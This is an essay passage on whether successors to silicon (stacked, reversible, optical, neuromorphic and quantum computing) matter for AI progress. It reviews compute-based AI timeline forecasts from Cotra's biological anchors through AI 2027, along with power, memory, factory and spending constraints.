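Kurzweil was right that chips would become three-dimensional, but manufacturers built the layers from silicon. Blackwell Ultra uses eight stacks of memory, each 12 chips high, according to NVIDIA. Flash memory, which stores data in phones and laptops, has hundreds of layers of cells.

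Processors are harder to stack because they give off much more heat. Blackwell Ultra's two pieces of silicon cover about 16 square centimetres and use up to 1,400 watts, or nearly 90 watts per square centimetre. Ten such layers would give off almost 900 watts per square centimetre, close to the 1,000 that a laboratory once removed with elaborate plumbing. Stacking could keep increasing the number of transistors in a given area, but most would have to stay switched off unless efficiency improved.

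### Reversible and optical computing

The CMOS ceiling does not apply to a computer that recovers the energy it puts into its circuits. Ordinary logic erases information. An AND gate that outputs 0 leaves no record of which of three possible pairs of inputs it received. Lloyd describes a reversible gate with three inputs and three outputs. The first two bits pass through unchanged, and the third flips only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends as the AND of the other two, which still hold the original inputs. Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1973 that any computation can be done in reversible steps.

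A reversible circuit can save energy by charging its wires gradually and then drawing the charge back out. The loss is roughly proportional to the speed, so a circuit that runs ten times slower loses a tenth as much energy per operation. But doing the same work in the same time then takes ten times as many circuits. As long as chips cost ten times as much as their electricity, the extra circuits cost far more than the energy they save.

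Laboratories have had small reversible circuits since the 1990s, and the start-up Vaire Computing made a test chip in 2025 that recovered part of its energy. These devices show that the principle works in silicon. A processor would need precise timing throughout, which Ho and colleagues expect to require a substantial redesign. Nobody has demonstrated a reversible chip that can compete with a GPU on AI work.

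Light already carries data between chips. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years* reports that a network switch with optical connections built into its package is in full production. Such connections reduce the energy wasted in long wires, but the computing is still electronic.

Computing with light is less advanced. When light beams pass through a network of adjustable components and combine, their brightness can represent the result of a matrix multiplication. In April 2025 the American company Lightmatter described in *Nature* a processor that ran standard image and language networks this way. It did 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on about 80 watts, or 8 × 10¹¹ per joule, less than two thirds of the H100's efficiency. The potential energy saving is hard to achieve because electronic circuits still have to store the numbers, do the other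 steps, and convert every input and output between light and voltage. Optical components are also micrometres across, so a chip can hold far fewer of them than electronic ones.

### Neuromorphic computing

Neuromorphic chips imitate parts of the brain's design. They keep memory close to the circuits that use it, and many send signals only when an artificial neuron fires. Katti and colleagues compare several with the H100. Their efficiency figure for the H100 assumes that it skips zeros. Without skipping, its efficiency is half that, 2.8 trillion 8-bit operations per joule.

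| Chip | Trillion operations per joule | Trillion operations per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intel Loihi 2 | 15 | 34 |
| SpiNNaker2 | 6.4 | 4.6 |
| IBM HERMES, low precision | 9.8 | 63 |
| IBM HERMES, high precision | 2.5 | 16 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 2.8 | 1,979 |

Loihi 2 is about five times as efficient as the H100, but matching one H100's speed would take almost 60 Loihi 2 chips. Its operations differ slightly from a GPU's, and its efficiency advantage depends on workloads in which most neurons are inactive. Mamaluy and colleagues point out that neuromorphic chips made in digital CMOS cannot exceed the limits of CMOS devices. Such chips can save energy by doing less work and moving less data, and they have been used where power is scarce, as when a Loihi chip controlled an insect-sized drone. Katti and colleagues do not expect neuromorphic chips to work alongside GPUs in data centres soon.

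HERMES falls outside the CMOS calculation because it computes inside its memory. Each memory cell stores a number as its electrical conductance. Applying a voltage to the cell multiplies the voltage by the conductance to produce a current, and the currents from many cells add up on a shared wire. The chip therefore doesn't have to fetch the stored numbers. But the cells vary and drift, and the results have to be converted back to digital form. In its more precise mode, HERMES is slightly less efficient than the H100.

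No neuromorphic chip is close to the brain's energy efficiency. IBM's TrueNorth used 65 milliwatts for a million artificial neurons with 256 synapses each, or about 0.25 nanowatts per synapse. The brain uses 20 watts for 100 trillion synapses, which is less than a thousandth as much power per synapse.

Katti and colleagues argue for new materials partly because they put the minimum energy of a CMOS operation at around 100 femtojoules. They cite the calculation by Ho and colleagues, but its central estimate is 0.2 femtojoules for a 4-bit operation and about 3.4 for a 16-bit one. Blackwell Ultra already uses 93 femtojoules per 4-bit operation. The better argument for computing in memory is the energy needed to move data, which remains even if arithmetic uses almost none.

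### Why quantum computers do not replace ordinary ones

Moravec and Kurzweil both mentioned quantum computers as possible successors to silicon. A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and describing n qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers. Reading the qubits gives only one answer, however, and a quantum algorithm helps only if it makes the contributions of the wrong answers cancel out. Otherwise the answer is random. Popular accounts often overlook this when they conclude that a quantum computer tries every answer at once.

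Researchers know how to use quantum computers to get an enormous gain on a few kinds of problem, such as factoring large numbers and simulating molecules. The gain is smaller for finding one item in an unsorted list of N. A quantum computer needs about √N steps instead of N, and mathematicians have proved that no quantum method can do much better. For most programs, nobody knows a useful shortcut. A quantum computer can still run them, but it must take the same steps as an ordinary computer, and each step takes much longer.

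Such a machine is poorly suited to neural networks. Loading their billions of parameters would in general take at least one step per parameter, and each reading would give only a little of the result.

Qubits also make frequent errors, so a useful machine has to combine many of them into one reliable qubit. Google reported in December 2024 that its error rate fell as it used more qubits in each reliable one, but the extra work still makes every operation slow. If a quantum computer did a million reliable operations per second, and a Blackwell Ultra GPU did 5 × 10¹⁵, the quantum computer would search a list faster only if the search took the GPU more than about two months, assuming each item took 1,000 operations to check. The GPU's owner could also divide the list among 100 GPUs and finish a two-month search in less than a day.

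## Forecasts that separate hardware, spending and algorithms, 2020 to 2026

Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil asked when a computer would match the speed of a brain. Most of the detailed forecasts since 2020 instead estimate when somebody could afford to train a sufficiently capable model, which also requires predicting budgets and methods. Ajeya Cotra established this approach in a long draft report in 2020. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Open Philanthropy had asked Cotra, one of its senior researchers, when human-level AI would arrive.

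### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra's target was transformative AI, by which she meant a model whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much compute it would take to train one with the methods of 2020. The brain's speed alone could not tell her, because training compute also depends on how much data the model needs. She therefore compared training with several biological quantities, or "anchors". A 2022 summary by Epoch AI gives these medians:

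| Anchor | Assumption | Median training compute | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | Training takes what a brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that needs 1 second to 17 minutes of experience per data point | 10³² | 65% for all three networks |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | |
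| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | Training repeats all the computing that nervous systems have ever done | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all the anchors are too low. For the network anchors, the calculation is

training compute = operations per second of experience × seconds per data point × number of data points

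The middle term is the effective horizon, roughly the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change made the model better or worse. A next-word prediction can be checked at once, while a plan for a research programme might take months to evaluate. Cotra considered the effective horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

The medians depend heavily on judgement. Carlsmith's middle figure for the brain is 10¹⁵ operations per second, which comes to about 10²⁴ operations in 32 years. Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor is 10,000 times higher. She argued that engineered devices are often less efficient than natural ones. A figure near 10²⁴ would also mean that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game StarCraft, had already come within a factor of ten of the computation needed for transformative AI.

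For the evolution anchor, she assumed that 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time, each computing as much as a nematode worm. A total of 10⁴¹ operations over a billion years comes to about 3,000 per second for each ancestor. Simulating the neurons of *C. elegans* in as much detail as Blue Brain would take about 20 million times as many. An error of that size would hardly change the median date, because the anchor has little weight and is already at the far end of the range.

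### The hardware curve

Cotra then made separate forecasts for the price of computing, the largest sum anybody would spend on a training run, and the efficiency of algorithms. She assumed the price would halve every 2.5 years and level off after a millionfold improvement. Spending would start at $1 billion in 2025, double about every two years, and stop at 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. The compute needed for a given result would halve every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor.

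These inputs gave an 8% chance that the compute would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The probability reached 50% in 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. In her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the estimates were "very much in flux".

*Transformative AI and Compute*, by the electrical engineer Lennart Heim, breaks down the hardware gains expected over the first 20 years. Better transistors contribute a factor of 3 and chips designed for deep learning a factor of 6. Spreading research costs over longer product lives, lower sale prices once designs change less often, and economies of scale contribute a factor of 2 each. The combined gain is a factor of 144, of which transistors account for only 22% in logarithmic terms. The last three factors depend on chip designs changing more slowly.

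A price that halves every 2.5 years falls about 4,000-fold between 2020 and 2050. Before any levelling off, the listed improvements would leave a factor of 28 unaccounted for. Cotra expected some of it to come from unforeseen improvements to silicon and some from "a transition to an exotic form of hardware". *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) quotes the passage, which names optical computing as the nearest candidate and three-dimensional circuits, reversible computing and quantum computing as more distant ones. The passage does not mention nanotubes or molecular machines. Cotra's forecast therefore depends partly on a successor to silicon, but mostly after 2040, where she trusted her hardware curve least.

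### Dates of 2040 and 2090 from one model

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040. Hadshar reports three corrections to the starting price of computing. NVIDIA's newest chip did two to three times as much computation per dollar as the one Cotra had used, large companies paid a half to a third of the rental price, and programs now used half of a chip's peak speed instead of a third. Together they make computing 6 to 14 times cheaper. The curves for hardware, spending and algorithms combined gain about 1.3 doublings a year, so the corrections bring the date forward by only two or three years. Much of the remaining shift came from requiring less of the models, because Cotra now thought that training them on short tasks such as programming might be enough to speed up AI research itself.

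By the corrected figures, a dollar in 2025 buys 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, so a $1 billion run does 3.8 × 10²⁷. The medium-horizon anchor is 3 × 10³⁴ operations, which is 23 doublings more. If algorithms also improve twofold every 2.5 years, the gap closes in about 2043. Cheaper computing and better algorithms contribute seven doublings each, and larger budgets contribute nearly nine.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, about similar quantities. Their median forecasts were that the price of computing would halve every 4.1 years and that spending on the largest training run would double only every 8.4 years, from $35 million in 2024. Using these inputs in Cotra's model moves its median date from 2050 to about 2090. Hadshar attributes the long-run difference in price forecasts mostly to doubts that a technology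 such as optical computing will arrive, but finds that the spending forecasts changed the date most.

By 2023 the superforecasters' figures for the price of computing and the largest training run were already wrong. Several had taken their starting prices from an outdated Wikipedia article. They also disagreed with the model itself. It gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 when run with their own inputs, but they put the chance at 3.75%.

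### Yudkowsky's objection and the record since

Yudkowsky objected to both Moravec's and Cotra's dates on the grounds that nobody can predict how new methods will change the compute AI needs. In his dialogue, a character representing Open Philanthropy answers that the estimate can still serve as a rough upper bound, since a better method would only make AI arrive sooner. Yudkowsky replies that people who do not know how to build a mind may need far more compute than the brain uses, so the upper bound may not hold.

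Both arguments are logically sound, but neither establishes how far the date should move. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, finds that progress has so far followed the measurable trends that Cotra relied on. It also credits Yudkowsky with identifying the direction of the error. He had argued that AI would come before 2050, either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because researchers found something better, and the first explanation now looks more likely.

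The retrospective attributes the error in Cotra's date mostly to her assumption that algorithms would improve only about 1.3-fold a year. Her model had effective compute (compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods) growing 3.6-fold a year. Figures from Epoch AI put the actual growth at 10.7-fold, with compute growing 3.6-fold and methods improving threefold. With these figures, a successor to her model gives 2030. The threefold rate is disputed. At the 2.1-fold rate that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed, effective compute would grow about 7.6-fold a year, and two thirds of the correction from 3.6-fold to 10.7-fold would remain on a logarithmic scale.

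The blogger Nostalgebraist had objected that the whole model was little more than the assumption that Moore's law continues. He was right that a few inputs determine the result, as the superforecasters' date of 2090 shows. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that Cotra put most of her work into the distribution of compute requirements, which spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, and relatively little into the curves that turn it into dates. She also used single values for the curves where she could have used ranges. Allowing for faster algorithms would have put more probability on the 2020s and 2030s.

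### What later forecasts assume about hardware

Epoch AI's later *Direct Approach interactive model* projects investment, hardware and algorithms separately, as Cotra did, but bases its compute requirement on scaling laws instead of biology.

*AI 2027*, a scenario the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025, came with a compute forecast by Romeo Dean. He expected the world's stock of AI computing to grow 2.25-fold a year until December 2027, with better chips contributing a factor of 1.35 a year and higher production a factor of 1.65. The leading company's compute would grow about 3.4-fold a year, because it would also take a larger share of the total. The forecast does not rely on new materials. In logarithmic terms, better chips provide about a quarter of the leading company's growth, the same share as in the record since 2020. If anything, Dean's forecast for the total was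 cautious, since the computing power sold each quarter grew 3.8-fold a year from 2023 to 2025.

The group's later model forecasts an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures an AI system's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person needs) that the system completes half the time. According to the August update (AI Futures Project, 2026), the original model uses these horizons to set the effective compute the coder requires. Measured performance therefore replaces Moravec's brain estimate. The update moved the forecast dates only slightly earlier. In answer to a reader, the AI Futures Project explained that growth in compute and human labour slows the further ahead the model looks, which spreads the later dates over more years. The model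 assumes this slowdown and does not include a successor to silicon that would prevent it.

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) still bases its forecast on a succession of computing paradigms. Its chart of computations per dollar now extends to graphics chips and Google's TPUs, which are all silicon. Kurzweil keeps his date of 2029 for human-level AI, and that date does not depend on nanotechnology. The AI now comes before the nanobots that would link brains to computers, which he expects in the 2030s.

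His claim that growth accelerates still has defenders. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* calculates that computing would become about 10 times cheaper between 2023 and 2030 if growth stayed exponential, and about 1,000 times cheaper if it accelerated. The post presents the second case as a possibility that would probably require a new paradigm. The accelerating curve required roughly a 15-fold gain in price-performance from early 2023 to the end of 2025, while Epoch AI's figures show a 2.5-fold gain.

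### Electricity, memory, factories and money

If new materials do not arrive in time, growth depends on making and powering more silicon chips. In a 2024 study of whether scaling could continue to 2030, Epoch AI found that electricity was the tightest constraint, followed by chip production. It judged that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be feasible by then. The largest known runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so a thousandfold increase over them would exceed that figure.

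Epoch AI put the power capacity of Colossus 2, the largest data centre in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. At the current growth rate of fivefold a year, training compute increases a thousandfold in 4.3 years. If chips double in energy efficiency every 2.7 years, they become three times as efficient in that time. A training run with a thousand times the compute of one that used all of Colossus 2 would then need about 315 gigawatts, unless it lasted longer. That is around two thirds of the average electricity consumption of the United States. Companies can spread a run across several sites to reduce the load on local power lines, but this doesn't reduce the total power needed.

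Memory was already scarce in 2026, and its price falls slowly in the long run. *Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines* cites a rate of decline since 2010 that would take 14 years to cut memory prices tenfold. That is 18% more memory per dollar each year, while Cotra's curve for computing requires 32% more operations per dollar. A forecast based only on operations per dollar leaves out the cost of memory, which matters more as arithmetic gets cheaper.

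Factories take longest to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates the wait at each level of a laboratory's investment in compute:

| Investment | What has to happen first | Wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | Half a year |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
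| $10 to 30 billion | Building a very large data centre or a power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building an advanced chip factory from scratch | 4 to 5 years |

A company that multiplies its budget every year therefore soon has to place orders years before it knows whether its previous model was worth the money.

Spending may be closest to a limit. Cotra capped the cost of a single training run at 1% of GDP, which Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* put at $233 billion for the United States in 2021. If costs kept growing 3.5-fold a year, a run that cost $1 billion in 2025 would reach this cap before 2030. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. That pays for much more than training.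 If it grew 3.5-fold a year, it would reach almost $9 trillion in 2028, more than a quarter of American GDP. Spending on training can grow that fast for a few years by taking a larger share of the total, but then its growth has to slow.

### A thousandfold increase with flat spending

Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year from the start of 2026 until companies stop increasing their spending. Growth then falls to 1.49-fold a year, the rate at which chip performance per dollar has been improving.

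| Spending flat from | Increase by then | Thousandfold increase reached | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | | Early 2030 | |
| 2030 | 625 times | Early 2031 | 1 year |
| 2028 | 25 times | Early 2037 | 7 years |
| 2026 | None | Early 2043 | 13 years |

In the 2028 case, a factor of 1,000 / 25 = 40 remains, which would take log 40 / log 1.49 = 9.3 years if performance per dollar improves by 49% a year. Epoch AI's interval for that rate, 36 to 66% a year, gives dates from 2035 to 2040.

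A successor technology would matter much more if budgets stopped growing. If nanotube chips then delivered the projected tenfold gain in 2032, they would complete the thousandfold increase that year, five years sooner than without them. If spending kept growing at its present rate, the increase would already have happened in 2030. Recent forecasts no longer include new materials because budgets have grown so fast.

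### Slower compute and slower algorithms

The table covers compute alone, and better methods could make up for some of the delay. How much they could make up depends on whether methods keep improving when compute growth slows, which the record of the past decade does not settle. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model the pessimistic case in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assume that time horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and that progress in algorithms depends on investment in compute. Both time horizon and compute grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. From these premises they derive that the growth rate of the time horizon must be proportional to the growth rate of compute, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too.

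They applied the model to a projection of OpenAI's compute in which growth slows. In that projection, AI systems complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests. The result depends on their stated assumption that there will be no "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips.

The rates in the *Astral Codex Ten* retrospective show how much this assumption matters. At 10.7-fold a year, effective compute grows a thousandfold in 2.9 years. If spending stays flat but algorithms still improve threefold a year, the same growth takes 4.6 years. If algorithmic progress also slows in proportion to compute growth, it takes 9.4 years. Flat spending therefore causes a delay of either under two years or more than six, depending only on how closely algorithmic progress follows compute,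 which nobody has measured well. Whitfill and colleagues offer some experimental evidence for their version, but they describe that evidence as limited.

In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord wrote that he expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". His reason has more to do with how much improvement compute brings than with how much compute will be available. In October 2025 he compared OpenAI's published charts and estimated that reinforcement learning takes twice as many orders of magnitude of compute as longer thinking does for the same improvement. Companies could increase the compute used for reinforcement learning about a millionfold while no more than doubling the cost of training, because they had started from almost nothing. Once reinforcement learning makes up half of that cost, another tenfold increase multiplies the total cost.

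This is a good argument about accounting, and it applies to any new method that costs little at first. It is weaker as a forecast of capability, because it assumes that reinforcement learning stays as inefficient as in a few early charts and that no other low-cost method appears. Other forecasters also expect a slowdown, but later. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) has compute growth slowing around 2029. A METR post, *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, suggests around 2030. In both forecasts, AI is speeding up AI research by then, starting around when models can do a month's work, so a difference of a few years in the slowdown's date determines whether the research speedup comes first.

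### Better chips as a product of AI

In the old forecasts, machine intelligence depended on nanotechnology or another successor to silicon. In several recent ones, AI comes first. In one ending of *AI 2027*, fusion power and quantum computers arrive in 2029, after superhuman AI. Kurzweil now also expects nanobots to come after human-level AI. One team of superforecasters noted that advanced AI might itself lower the price of computing in unpredictable ways.

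The argument that AI will invent a successor to silicon is circular only if that AI needs the successor in order to exist. If silicon chips and larger budgets can supply enough compute to train the AI, it can come first and then invent the successor. *AI 2027* is not circular, whether or not its forecast is correct, because it predicts a superhuman programmer trained on ordinary chips. A forecaster who accepts that silicon will fall short, but says that AI will find the replacement, has assumed the conclusion, because that AI could not be trained without the replacement.

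AI too weak to replace researchers could still help them build better AI sooner, which would gradually speed them up further. Tom Davidson added this feedback to Cotra's model in 2023, along with research spending that rises as AI improves, and the median date moved from 2053 to 2043. The loop resembles the one in Kurzweil's growth model. Each step uses only what the previous one produced, so the loop is not circular, but its speed depends on how much current systems help researchers.

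The measured help from AI with hardware has so far been small. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose and test programs, had found a way to remove unneeded bits from an arithmetic circuit in an upcoming TPU. A scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, and a faster matrix routine cut the training time of a Gemini model by 1%. If computing per dollar grows 49% a year, a 1% gain equals about nine days of growth.

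More capable systems will presumably do better at design, where they can test ideas in software. New materials are harder. To make nanotube chips, for example, engineers still need a way to place billions of tubes at regular spacing, and finding one takes experiments on real wafers. If an AI solved that problem in 2029, a new factory would still take four to five years by Epoch AI's figures, so the first large supply of these chips would come in 2033 or 2034 unless the AI also found a way to build factories faster.
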